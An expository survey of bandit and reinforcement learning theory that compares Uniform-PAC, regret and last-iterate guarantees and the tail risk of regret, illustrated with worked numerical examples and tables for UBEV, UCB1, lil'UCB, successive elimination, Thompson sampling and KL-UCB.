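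The regret bound comes from ranking the errors by size. Suppose for simplicity that at most C₂/ε² errors are bigger than ε. If the k-th largest error is bigger than ε, then at least k errors are, so k can't exceed C₂/ε². The k-th largest error is therefore at most √(C₂/k). Adding these up for k = 1 to T gives at most 2√(C₂T). With C₂ = 100 and a million rounds, the bound is 20,000.

But low regret does not imply Uniform-PAC, since the forced-error learner has regret of order √T and is not Uniform-PAC. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) also notes that an algorithm with sublinear regret may make errors larger than ε infinitely often and never learn the best policy.

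Uniform-PAC still doesn't control when errors happen. A limit of 100/ε² allows about 100 errors of nearly maximal size, and all of them could follow a billion perfect rounds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that this could be catastrophic where safety is critical. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that Uniform-PAC allows a learner to take the worst arms over a very long but finite horizon. Dann and colleagues' Theorem 1 also implies that no algorithm can satisfy Uniform-PAC and have sublinear expected regret at every horizon.

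### The UBEV algorithm

Dann and colleagues constructed UBEV ("Upper Bounding the Expected Next State Value") to show that the criterion is achievable. UBEV is a reinforcement learning algorithm, so its actions affect both its immediate reward and the situations it faces next.

The learner plays episodes of H steps each. At each step it observes which of S states it is in, takes one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with unknown probabilities. A policy specifies an action for every state and step. Here a round is a whole episode, and the gap, which is at most H, is the best policy's expected total reward minus that of the policy followed. Each episode starts afresh, so damage done in one can't carry over into the next.

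UBEV works as follows:

1. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps the number of visits n, the total reward and a count of the states that came next.
2. Before each episode it plans backward from the last step. It values each action at its average reward, plus the average value of the states that followed it, plus a margin for uncertainty. It caps both parts at the highest values they could have.
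3. In each state it picks the action with the highest of these optimistic values.
4. It follows the resulting policy for one episode, updates the counts and returns to step 2.

The margin is based on the width

φ = √[(2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n],

where ln ln n counts as zero for the smallest values of n. UBEV adds φ to the average reward and (H − t)·φ to the value of what follows step t, since an error about the next state can affect all the remaining steps. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, φ is about 0.38 after 100 visits, 0.040 after 10,000 and 0.0041 after a million.

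The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of n random draws strays from the true mean as n grows. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, checked after every draw, would eventually miss the mean. But the largest deviations shrink like √(ln ln n / n), so a slightly wider interval can hold at every n simultaneously. The extra width is small because 2 ln ln n rises only from 3.1 to 5.3 between 100 visits and a million, while the other term in the numerator stays at 11.4.

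Two features of φ matter for Uniform-PAC. It doesn't depend on ε, whereas the widths in earlier PAC algorithms did. It also depends on the number of visits rather than the number of episodes played, so its margin for an action doesn't grow just because the learner hasn't taken that action. One reviewer asked whether the older algorithms would be Uniform-PAC without the rule that makes them stop learning, and noted that an earlier paper had found that continued learning worked better in experiments. Removing the rule alone would not remove ε from the widths or make them hold at every n.

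The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the widths hold in every episode. When they do, the optimistic value of UBEV's policy is at least as high as the true value of the best policy, so the gap is at most the difference between the optimistic and true values of UBEV's policy. This difference can exceed ε only if the policy is likely to visit combinations of state, action and step whose widths are still large. Those visits shrink the widths, so the difference can exceed ε only a limited number of times. Because the width φ shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, bringing it below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² visits.

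### How large the finite limit is

Theorem 4 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every ε together, the number of episodes with a gap larger than ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S),

multiplied by logarithmic factors. Consider a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and let ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible gap. The first factor is 500,000 and the second is 10, so the limit is 5 million episodes before the logarithmic factors. With the explicit constants from the proof, it is about 4 billion. If every episode were the treatment of one patient, a limit of this size might protect nobody.

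The limit is smaller for worse errors, but still large. For gaps above 9, out of a maximum of 10, the same formula gives about 62,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The schedule of perfect squares doesn't produce its 62,000th error until round 3.8 billion. In a run of any realistic length, the learner that never stops making errors could therefore have a much better guarantee against severe ones.

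Dann and colleagues prove that for small ε, no algorithm can have a PAC limit below the order of SAH³/ε². That expression equals 50,000 in the example, though ε = 1 may be too large for the theorem to apply. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm called MVP that matches this rate on a related task, finding a policy with a gap of at most ε after on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. A user can train for that long before adopting a policy, but the figure doesn't limit the errors of a learner that keeps exploring afterward.

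These limits all grow with the number of states, so they are useless for problems with millions of them. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the criterion to learners that generalise across states, using a model linear in a set of features. A theorem in *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a limit of order d²H⁶/ε², where d is the dimension of the linear model, but it counts only errors that exceed ε plus a fixed amount. Errors below that fixed amount could continue forever, as they can under an ordinary PAC guarantee.

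UBEV did much better in simulations than its limit suggests. Dann and colleagues generated random problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, and ran each algorithm for up to 10 million episodes. With 200 states, UBEV learned a nearly optimal policy about ten times faster than the other PAC algorithms. Three of those (MedianPAC, Delayed Q-Learning and MoRMax) improved on their initial policies only in the smallest problems. UBEV did better even though Dann and colleagues helped some of its competitors by cutting the waiting time between policy updates, to a thousandth for Delayed Q-Learning and MoRMax and to a millionth for another algorithm, UCFH. Without these cuts, Delayed Q-Learning, MoRMax and UCFH would not have updated their policies even once in 10 million episodes with 5 states.

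Posterior sampling, which draws a plausible model of the problem at random and follows the best policy for it, learned much faster than UBEV but had no comparable guarantee. UBEV matched its speed only when Dann and colleagues shrank UBEV's margins to a tenth of their proper width, so its proof no longer applied.

The theorem can't explain UBEV's good results. Even with 5 states and the accuracy used in the simulations, ε = 0.1, the theorem's limit is 75 million episodes before logarithmic factors, more than seven times the length of the run. The simulations also provide little evidence about severe errors, because the published curves show expected reward averaged over 1,000 episodes. One episode with the worst possible policy would lower that average by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 10.

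## Algorithms that retry bad actions and algorithms that discard them

UBEV's margin for an action depends only on how often it has tried that action. In UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, the margin also grows with the number of rounds played, so UCB1 keeps retrying every action forever, no matter how badly that action has done.

In the examples below, each trial of an arm either succeeds or fails, and gaps are differences in success rate.

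### Why UCB1 returns to every arm

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed UCB1, whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". The learner first tries every arm once. In each later round t it takes the arm with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that arm. The second term is the margin.

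While the learner isn't choosing an arm, the arm's average and n stay fixed, but ln t keeps rising. The margin therefore grows without limit, and the arm eventually has the highest value again.

Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and that the observed averages match these rates exactly. By round 1,000,000, UCB1 has tried the worse arm about 169 times. After that, it tries the arm again each time the number of rounds grows by another 7 or 8%. By round one trillion, it has made this error about 346 times in total. The errors become rarer, but each still lowers the probability of success by 0.4.

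The logarithm brings the learner back to a good arm that had an unlucky start, though on rare runs this can take a very long time. Dann and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning algorithms UCRL2 and UCBVI have a similar term in their margins and so try every action in every state infinitely often.

### How many severe errors an efficient learner makes

No good learner can avoid these retries completely. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* credits Lai and Robbins with the first proof that regret must grow at least logarithmically. Their 1985 result concerns learners that do well on every problem, in the sense that expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T. For arms that succeed or fail, such a learner must try an arm with success rate p, when the best arm has rate q, at least about

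ln T / kl(p, q) times on average, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one trial gives that the arm's rate is p rather than q. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, it is 0.511. After n typical trials, the results are less likely under a rate of 0.9 than under 0.5 by a factor of about e^(0.511n). The learner can't stop trying the arm much before this factor reaches T, because the arm's rate might be slightly above 0.9, and abandoning it would then lose reward in every remaining round. At T = 1,000,000, that takes about 27 trials.

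If the worse arm has a success rate of 0.88, one trial gives 0.0021 units of evidence and the learner needs about 6,570 trials. For several arms compared with a best arm at 0.9, the table gives the leading term of the limit and the number of times UCB1 tries each arm when the averages are exact.

| Success rate of worse arm | Gap | Trials required in a million rounds | Regret from these trials | Trials by UCB1 |
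|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 27 | 11 | 169 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 311 | 31 | 2,490 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 6,570 | 131 | 42,900 |

The limit is a lower bound that becomes exact only as T grows. But some algorithms match it in the long run, and these make severe errors far less often than trivial ones. Halving an arm's gap roughly quadruples the number of times they try it and doubles the regret it adds, so most of their regret comes from arms that are almost as good as the best.

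Total regret only loosely limits the number of severe errors. With three arms at 0.9, 0.88 and 0.5, an efficient learner has a regret of about 142 after a million rounds. The counting inequality N(ε) ≤ R/ε would allow 355 errors of size 0.4, but the learner makes about 27. Published regret bounds are looser still. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Cesa-Bianchi) gives a bound for UCB1 of (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, where Δ is the smallest positive gap. For two arms with a gap of 0.4, this is about 563 over a million rounds, which would allow about 1,400 errors of that size.

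### Why low expected regret requires endless retries

Theorem 1 of Dann and colleagues shows that a learner with sublinear expected regret at every horizon on every two-armed problem of this type must try each arm infinitely often with probability 1. The Lai–Robbins result concerns averages over many runs, so it does not exclude a learner that stops retrying a bad arm on some of them.

The proof compares two problems that are hard to tell apart. Arm 1 has a success rate of ½ + α/2 in both. Arm 2 has a rate of ½ in the first problem, where it is the worse arm, and ½ + α in the second, where it is the better one.

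1. Suppose that in the first problem there is a probability β above zero that the learner tries arm 2 at most N times over an unlimited run.
2. The learner sees a difference between the problems only when it tries arm 2. Each result of such a trial is at least 1 − 2α times as likely in the second problem as in the first.
3. In the second problem, the learner therefore also tries arm 2 at most N times with a probability of at least β(1 − 2α)^N.
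4. On those runs it takes the worse arm in all but N rounds and loses α/2 each time. Its expected regret is at least (T − N)·β(1 − 2α)^N·α/2, which grows in proportion to T.

So a learner that might give up on an arm in the first problem has linear expected regret in the second. The same reasoning applies to an arm with a large gap, because a better arm could have produced the same failures, however many there were.

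This chance can be so small that the theorem doesn't matter in practice. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a learner that stops after 10 trials has an expected regret of at least about 2,700 over a million rounds. If it stops after 100 trials, the proof gives a lower bound of only about 0.000005, which would exceed √T only after about 4 × 10²² rounds. A learner must keep retrying forever to have a guarantee that covers every horizon, but one with a realistic deadline can stop retrying.

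### What each restart retries

The doubling trick causes additional retries because each restart discards all the data. With blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, the learner starts with no data 20 times in a million rounds, the last time in round 524,288. Each time, it has to try every arm again, including any that failed in every earlier trial.

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 26 trials of the worse arm in the last block alone. A learner that had kept its data would need only one or two more trials of that arm in those rounds. Over the million rounds, restarting raises the number of trials of the worse arm from about 27 to roughly 250. A tenth of the additional trials come after the learner has had half a million rounds of evidence against the arm.

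### A limit on the error in every round

Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that excludes the large late errors that Uniform-PAC allows. A learner has their uniform last-iterate guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ(Aₜ) ≤ F(δ, t) in every round t,

where F is built from powers of ln t and 1/t and depends on δ only through powers of ln(1/δ). Taken literally, the definition also admits a constant F of 1, which every learner satisfies. The guarantee is useful only if F shrinks towards zero.

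The limit on the error in round t can't shrink faster than about 1/√t for every problem. If the error were at most t^(−0.6), for example, the errors over T rounds would add up to at most about 2.5·T^0.4, which would contradict the lower bound of order √T on regret. A limit of order 1/√t adds up to order √T, so it is the best possible. Liu and colleagues call a learner near-optimal if it achieves this limit up to logarithmic factors.

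A limit F on the error in each round implies the weaker guarantees. If F is C/√t, errors larger than ε can't occur after round C²/ε², so there are at most C²/ε² of them, as Uniform-PAC requires. Once F falls below the smallest positive gap, the learner makes no further errors and its regret stops growing.

### How elimination achieves it

Elimination algorithms discard arms permanently. Successive elimination, one of the simplest, works as follows:

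1. Start with all K arms active, and try the active arms in turn.
2. After s trials of an arm, compute the interval from its average minus w to its average plus w, where w = √(ln(4Ks²/δ)/(2s)).
3. Discard an arm if its whole interval lies below the interval of another active arm.
4. Continue with the remaining arms.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true success rate at all times. The best arm then stays active, because its interval can't lie entirely below another arm's.

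The learner takes the active arms in turn, so an arm that is still active in round t has had at least about t/K trials. Its interval and the best arm's are therefore narrow. If the arm's gap were much larger than the widths of these intervals, they would not overlap and the learner would have discarded the arm. So the arms the learner still takes all have small gaps.

Ignoring constants, Liu and colleagues obtain a limit of √(K ln(Kt/δ)/t). Their proof gives √(14K ln(4Kt²/δ)/t). For 10 arms and δ = 0.05:

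| Round | Limit on the error, ignoring constants | Limit with the proof's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0078 |

No gap can exceed 1, so a limit of 1 or more rules nothing out. With the proof's constants, the guarantee excludes no errors in the first 3,200 rounds, and it excludes errors of size 0.4 only after about round 23,500. The algorithm itself does better than the guarantee. If the averages were exact, it would discard an arm with a gap of 0.4 by about round 2,200.

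Other algorithms can achieve the same rate. Liu and colleagues run Exp3.P, the high-probability method for adversarial bandits, in phases of increasing length, and at the end of each phase they discard the arms that did badly.

### Why UCB1 and lil'UCB fall short

UCB1 can't guarantee a bound F on its error in each round that shrinks to zero. Once F fell below the smallest positive gap, UCB1 could never choose a suboptimal arm again. But when UCB1 stops choosing an arm, that arm's confidence margin keeps growing with ln t, so UCB1 eventually chooses it again.

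lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm from 2014, removes the logarithm of time. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the margin after n trials is

√((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n),

with ln ln n counted as zero for the smallest values of n. As in UBEV, this margin doesn't change while the learner leaves the arm alone. The total number of severe errors is therefore finite, and lil'UCB is Uniform-PAC at a near-optimal rate.

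The last severe error can still come very late. With δ = 0.05 and two arms that always pay 0.9 and 0.5, the worse arm's margin after 37 trials is 0.4051, slightly more than the gap of 0.4. The learner tries the worse arm again only when the better arm's margin falls below 0.0051, in about round 283,000. This 38th trial brings the worse arm's margin below 0.4, so the learner never tries it again.

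Liu and colleagues prove that this happens for every sufficiently small gap. The last error comes so late that its size is at least of order t^(−1/4), whereas elimination keeps errors to order t^(−1/2). At round 1,000,000 these rates are 0.03 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The uniform last-iterate guarantee at its best rate is therefore strictly stronger than Uniform-PAC. The result does not settle whether lil'UCB has such a guarantee at a slower rate.

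A stronger guarantee doesn't necessarily mean fewer severe errors, however. For the same two arms, the three algorithms take the worse one this many times:

| Up to round | UCB1 | lil'UCB | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 36 | 21 | 195 |
| 1,000,000 | 169 | 38 | 195 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 346 | 38 | 195 |

Successive elimination makes five times as many errors as lil'UCB because it alternates between the arms until it can discard one. It makes all of these errors in the first 390 rounds, when its guarantee does not limit their size. Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret than elimination algorithms at first, but higher regret after some later point. They suggest identifying that point before using elimination in high-stakes settings. Here, UCB1's regret overtakes that of successive elimination at about round 7 million.

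If all severe errors are equally bad, lil'UCB is the best choice in this example. Elimination is better only if late errors matter much more than early ones, for instance because a treatment has become standard practice by then. The comparison leaves out noise, which would change all of these numbers.

### The price of discarding an arm

Successive elimination can discard the best arm if its confidence intervals miss the true means, which happens with probability at most δ. The learner then never tries that arm again and makes an error in every remaining round. With δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.4, such a run has a regret of about 400,000 over a million rounds, and these runs could contribute as much as 20,000 to the expected regret. UCB1's regret in the noise-free example is about 68.

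A better elimination rule can't remove this problem for every horizon. Any learner with a shrinking last-iterate guarantee is Uniform-PAC, so by Theorem 1 of Dann and colleagues it can't have sublinear expected regret across all horizons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

When the horizon is known, the added regret is modest. With δ at one in a million, wrongly discarding the better arm adds at most 0.4 to the expected regret over a million rounds. The wider intervals raise the number of trials of the worse arm from 195 to about 345. But if the learner continues for a trillion rounds with the same δ, wrongly discarding the better arm could increase the expected regret by as much as 400,000.

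The guarantee requires much more data and memory in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that limits the gap after t episodes to order √(S³AH⁵/t)·ln(tSAH/δ), for S states, A actions and H steps. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this limit falls below 10, the largest possible gap, only after about 4.7 billion episodes. The algorithm also keeps a list of all deterministic policies, and this small problem has 5¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁷⁰. The algorithm is meant to show that the guarantee is achievable.

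### Learners that choose at random

Work from 2025 and 2026 studies learners that choose each action at random, with probabilities that change over time. One can measure the error of such a learner in a round by its expected gap, which is each arm's gap times the probability of taking that arm, summed over all arms. If a learner takes an arm with a gap of 1 with probability 1/1,000 in every round, and otherwise takes an arm with a gap of 0, its expected gap is 0.001 in every round.

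This measure partly avoids the conflict in Theorem 1. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* argues that the theorem's conclusion about PAC guarantees assumes deterministic learners, and analyses Thompson sampling as a counterexample. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each arm from a distribution that narrows as the arm is tried more often, then takes the arm with the highest draw. For every ε, the average number of rounds in which its expected gap exceeds ε is finite, even over an unlimited run. For two arms with a gap of 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the bound on this average is about 2,700 rounds, ignoring constants.

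The expected gap therefore tends to zero with probability 1. Liu and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, allows the learner to fail permanently with probability up to δ. Thompson sampling also has near-optimal expected regret, and the paper proves that no deterministic learner can match its guarantee on every problem.

But the first part of Dann and colleagues' proof allows for randomness, so Thompson sampling still takes every arm infinitely often. A small expected gap can mean either a guaranteed small error or a small chance of a severe one. The low probability of choosing a bad treatment doesn't reduce the harm to someone who receives it.

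*Small steps no more* (2025) proves something similar for gradient bandits, which adjust the probability of taking each arm after every result. The probability of taking the best arm tends to 1, and the average gap over T rounds falls at a rate of ln T/T. But the learner still takes at least one worse arm infinitely often, because the probability of taking it shrinks too slowly for the sum over all rounds to be finite. If that probability were 1/t in round t, the learner would take the arm about 14 times in the first million rounds and about 14 more times by round one trillion.

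How the learner randomises also matters. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that low regret requires a good strategy in most rounds, whereas last-iterate convergence requires one in every round. A learner that usually takes the arm that looks best, but takes a random arm with a small probability p, can't achieve the 1/√t rate. The random choices add about p to the error in each round, and after t rounds they have produced about pt observations, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√(pt). The best compromise is p = t^(−1/3), which gives an error of about 0.01 at round 1,000,000, compared with 0.001 at the 1/√t rate. The paper's algorithm explores only among actions that are still plausibly good, as elimination does.

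An algorithm can meet a guarantee on the expected gap and still make severe errors at a constant rate. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes an algorithm for a known ε that begins with successive elimination. It then takes the arm with the best average, except that with probability ε/4 it picks any arm at random, in case it was wrong to discard one. Suppose there are two arms, the gap is 1 and ε = 0.1. Once the better arm has the higher average, the second phase takes the worse arm in about one round out of 80, which is about 12,500 maximal errors per million rounds for as long as the algorithm runs. But the expected gap in each round is 0.0125, so none of these rounds counts as an error larger than ε.

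## Rare runs in which a bandit algorithm settles on the wrong action

A bandit algorithm that retries every arm forever will eventually return to a good arm that had an unlucky start, but the run may end before then. A bound on expected regret limits the average over all runs, including these, but someone who deploys the algorithm once gets only one run.

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show how often this happens to efficient algorithms. Their theorem covers algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins rate, such as KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose margins are fitted to the type of reward, and some forms of Thompson sampling. For many types of reward, including normally distributed ones with a known variance, the chance that pseudo-regret exceeds x is roughly

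P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x up to values proportional to T. The theorem fixes only the power of x, so constants and logarithmic factors could change the actual probability considerably.

Suppose a company runs such an algorithm separately at 1,000 sites, for 1,000 rounds each. Ignoring constants, about one site will use the wrong arm for most of its run. With two arms, a gap of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, that site's regret can reach 300, compared with about 46 at a typical site. The bad site adds at most 0.3 to the average regret over all sites, so a company that monitored only the average could easily miss the problem.

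A tail much heavier than 1/x would make expected regret grow faster than logarithmically. Expected regret is the area under the tail, and the area under 1/x from 1 to T is ln T. Efficient algorithms therefore have about the heaviest tail that their expected regret allows.

### How a good arm gets starved

Large regret usually begins when the best arm's first few results happen to be poor. Its average falls below the second arm's and the learner mostly stops trying it, so few new results come in to correct the average.

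The opposite mistake, overrating a bad arm, tends to correct itself because the learner keeps using that arm. To lose an amount proportional to T by overrating an arm, the learner would need a number of unusually good results proportional to T, whereas underrating the best arm can cause such a loss after only about ln T unusually bad results. Fan and Glynn prove that on runs with large regret, the averages of the overused arms are nearly always close to their true means.

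The proof compares two problems, as the proof of endless retries did. Suppose rewards have a variance of 1, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.1, and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.

1. Consider a second problem that differs only in the mean of arm 1, which is now some number m below 0.
2. In the second problem arm 2 is the best. An efficient learner tries arm 1 about ln T / d(m, 0) times and takes arm 2 in the remaining rounds. Here d(m, a) = (m − a)²/2 is the evidence that one trial gives for a mean of m over a mean of a.
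3. In the real problem, each typical result of those trials is less likely by a factor of about e^(−d(m, 0.1)). All of them together are less likely by a factor of about T^(−d(m, 0.1)/d(m, 0)).
4. In the real problem, the learner therefore takes arm 2 in nearly every round with at least about that probability.

The argument works for every m below 0. The exponent is −1.21 for m = −1 and −1.02 for m = −10, and it approaches −1 as m decreases. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of order ln T / T on the probability of regret proportional to T, so the exponent is exactly −1.

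This limit can be a poor guide when the gap is large and the run is short. With a gap of one standard deviation and 1,000 rounds, a single result would have to be more than 4.5 standard deviations below the best arm's mean to keep KL-UCB away from that arm for the whole run. A result that low occurs less than once in 250,000 trials. The experiments with normally distributed rewards all use a gap of 0.1, so they don't test such cases.

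### Terrible arms and slightly worse ones

If each trial either succeeds or fails, the tail is lighter than 1/x, and by much more when the second arm is terrible. Suppose the best arm has a success rate of 0.9. The most likely way for KL-UCB to abandon it is an initial run of failures. After n failures in a row, the learner stays away for the rest of the run if n is at least ln T / −ln(1 − p), where p is the other arm's success rate. The chance of this is 0.1ⁿ. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants:

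| Success rate of other arm | Gap | Failures needed | Chance of settling on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 9 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 131 | 10⁻¹³¹ |

With the arm at 0.5, the exponent is −3.3 instead of −1, and it approaches −1 as the gap between the arms shrinks. In simulations where the best arm had a success rate of 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525 and the other arm had a rate of 0.4, the exponents were close to the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46.

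With more than two arms, the learner settles on the third-best arm only if both better arms return unusually low rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, the chance of this over T rounds is about 1/T². Among 1,000 sites running 1,000 rounds each, about one would settle on the second-best arm, but the chance that any site settles on the third-best would be about 1 in 1,000. The 1/x tail therefore mostly describes runs that settle on the second-best arm, which may be only slightly worse than the best.

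*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that assume much less about the distribution of rewards. It gives the first upper bound on the regret tail for efficient algorithms of this kind. When rewards take finitely many values, this bound matches the lower bound exactly. The paper also shows that the tail need not be 1/x for some broad classes of reward. For example, an arm whose reward is always exactly 1 can't start with a run of low rewards.

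### Higher moments and wrong assumptions

In earlier work, Fan and Glynn found that regret on typical long runs is approximately normally distributed. With a gap of 0.3, a variance of 1 and a million rounds, their formulas give a mean regret of about 92 and a standard deviation of about 35.

The rare runs dominate any measure that gives extra weight to large losses. A regret of order T with probability of order 1/T adds about T²/T = T to the average squared regret. When the probability that regret exceeds x falls as 1/x, the average squared regret therefore grows almost in proportion to T, although the variation among typical runs would suggest growth like (ln T)². More generally, the average of regret to the power p grows almost as fast as T^(p−1) for any p above 1. Minimising expected regret does not control these higher averages.

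The tail of the regret distribution becomes much heavier if the algorithm assumes too little noise. If KL-UCB assumes a variance of σ² but the true variance is σ₀², the chance of regret proportional to T is about T^(−σ²/σ₀²). Ignoring constants, the number of failed sites in the fleet rises from about 1 to about 32 when the true variance is twice the assumed one, and to about 180 when it is four times as large. Simulations with true variances from 1 to 4 agreed with the formula.

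If the assumed variance is even slightly too low, as Fan and Glynn stress, expected regret eventually grows like a power of T instead of ln T. For small errors, though, the change may never matter in practice. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, the exponent is about 0.09, and T^0.09 overtakes ln T only when T is more than 10¹⁷.

Dependence between results also makes failure more likely, because unlucky results then come in clusters. If each result keeps half of the previous result's deviation from the mean, the exponent is at least −1/3 even when the algorithm uses the right variance. That would mean about 100 failed sites out of 1,000. The same problem arises with success-or-failure rewards. For a best arm with a long-run success rate of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is −1.34 if results are independent, but −0.58 if the arm succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success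 and only 0.5 after a failure.

### More exploration

Fan and Glynn make large regret less likely by modifying KL-UCB to require 1 + b times as much evidence before it mostly stops choosing an arm. The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b) or steeper, and expected regret grows by a factor of about 1 + b. With b = 1, the chance that a site fails falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, while expected regret roughly doubles. The same change keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one. In simulations over 7,000 rounds, with b from 0 to 0.75, the exponents matched the predictions.

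If the chance of regret proportional to the number of rounds T is of order T^(−(1+b)) or smaller on every problem, the algorithm's expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins rate.

UCB1 already includes a large safety factor of this kind. Its margin is twice as wide as rewards between 0 and 1 require, which corresponds to b = 3. Its chance of regret proportional to T is therefore of order 1/T⁴ or less, which partly justifies its many retries.

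### Making failure exponentially rare

Multiplying logarithmic exploration by a constant can change only the power of T in the probability of such a run. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove more generally that if a learner's expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each fixed problem, its chance of regret proportional to T can't shrink as fast as exp(−T^β) for any β above 0.

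They therefore give up near-logarithmic regret on easy problems and aim only for the best worst-case rate, which is √T up to logarithmic factors. They replace the usual margin after n trials, σ√(η ln T / n), with

σ√(ηT ln T) / n,

where σ is the scale of the noise and η is a tuning constant. This margin is wider by a factor of √(T/n). It forces the learner to try both arms about √T times at the start, but it then shrinks faster than the usual one. With two arms, the chance of regret proportional to T falls to order exp(−c√T) for some constant c. No learner with the best worst-case rate can achieve a larger power of T in the exponent.

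An elimination algorithm wrongly discards the best arm and then loses heavily only if the noise after n trials exceeds both the margin and the gap Δ. The chance of exceeding the margin is about exp(−T/n), and the chance of exceeding the gap is about exp(−nΔ²). The first is tiny when n is small and the second is tiny when n is large, so the most dangerous case is in between, at about n = √T/Δ, where both are about exp(−Δ√T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

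| Rounds T | 1/T | exp(−√T) | exp(−0.1√T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The last column shows that the guarantee's usefulness on short runs depends on the constant in the exponent. For two arms, σ = 1 and η = 4, the theorem bounds the probability of losing 250,000 in a million rounds at about 10⁻⁴⁴. For a loss of 250 in 1,000 rounds, the same formula gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on the probability.

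The lighter tail can require many more ordinary errors. Suppose successive elimination uses the new margin with η = 4 on rewards between 0 and 1, for which σ is at most ½. With a gap of 0.4, a million rounds and exact averages, it tries the worse arm about 18,600 times before discarding it, compared with 195 times with ordinary margins. A 1-in-a-million chance of using the wrong arm for a million rounds adds only one error per run on average. If every error harms a different patient, preventing such runs this way would harm far more people than it protects. The new margin makes sense if a single failed run would be ruinous, or if a much smaller η is enough.

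Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested their new margin in 5,000 simulated runs of 500 rounds, using two arms with mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and a noise level of 1. Always choosing the better arm would give an average total reward of 400. With the narrowest margin they tried, standard UCB averaged about 350, and a noticeable share of its runs totaled only about 100, the average for always choosing the worse arm. With the new margin at the same setting, the average was 393 and such runs almost never occurred.

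That comparison makes standard UCB look weaker than it is, because even the widest margin tested was little more than half of what the Lai–Robbins rate requires for this noise. With that margin, standard UCB averaged 390. The new method can also be badly tuned. With four arms and the widest setting, it averaged 310, while standard UCB averaged 369.

### Between logarithmic regret and √T

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) describes the tradeoff between these two extremes. If expected regret on each fixed problem can grow like T^β, the chance of regret proportional to T can fall to about exp(−T^β), but no further. This is because the limit on expected regret also limits the learner to about T^β trials of an arm that looks bad. If that arm is actually the best, the learner will keep neglecting it only if it gives poor rewards in those trials, and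 the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of trials. With only about ln T trials, the chance falls only as a power of T.

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| β | Expected regret on a fixed problem | Chance of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | logarithmic | a power of 1/T |
| 1/4 | 32 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

Few users would need a probability below 10⁻¹⁴, but the middle row is a less attractive compromise than it looks because the omitted factors are large. The proven bound on expected regret includes a factor of ln T/Δ, which raises 32 to about 1,100 for a gap of 0.4.

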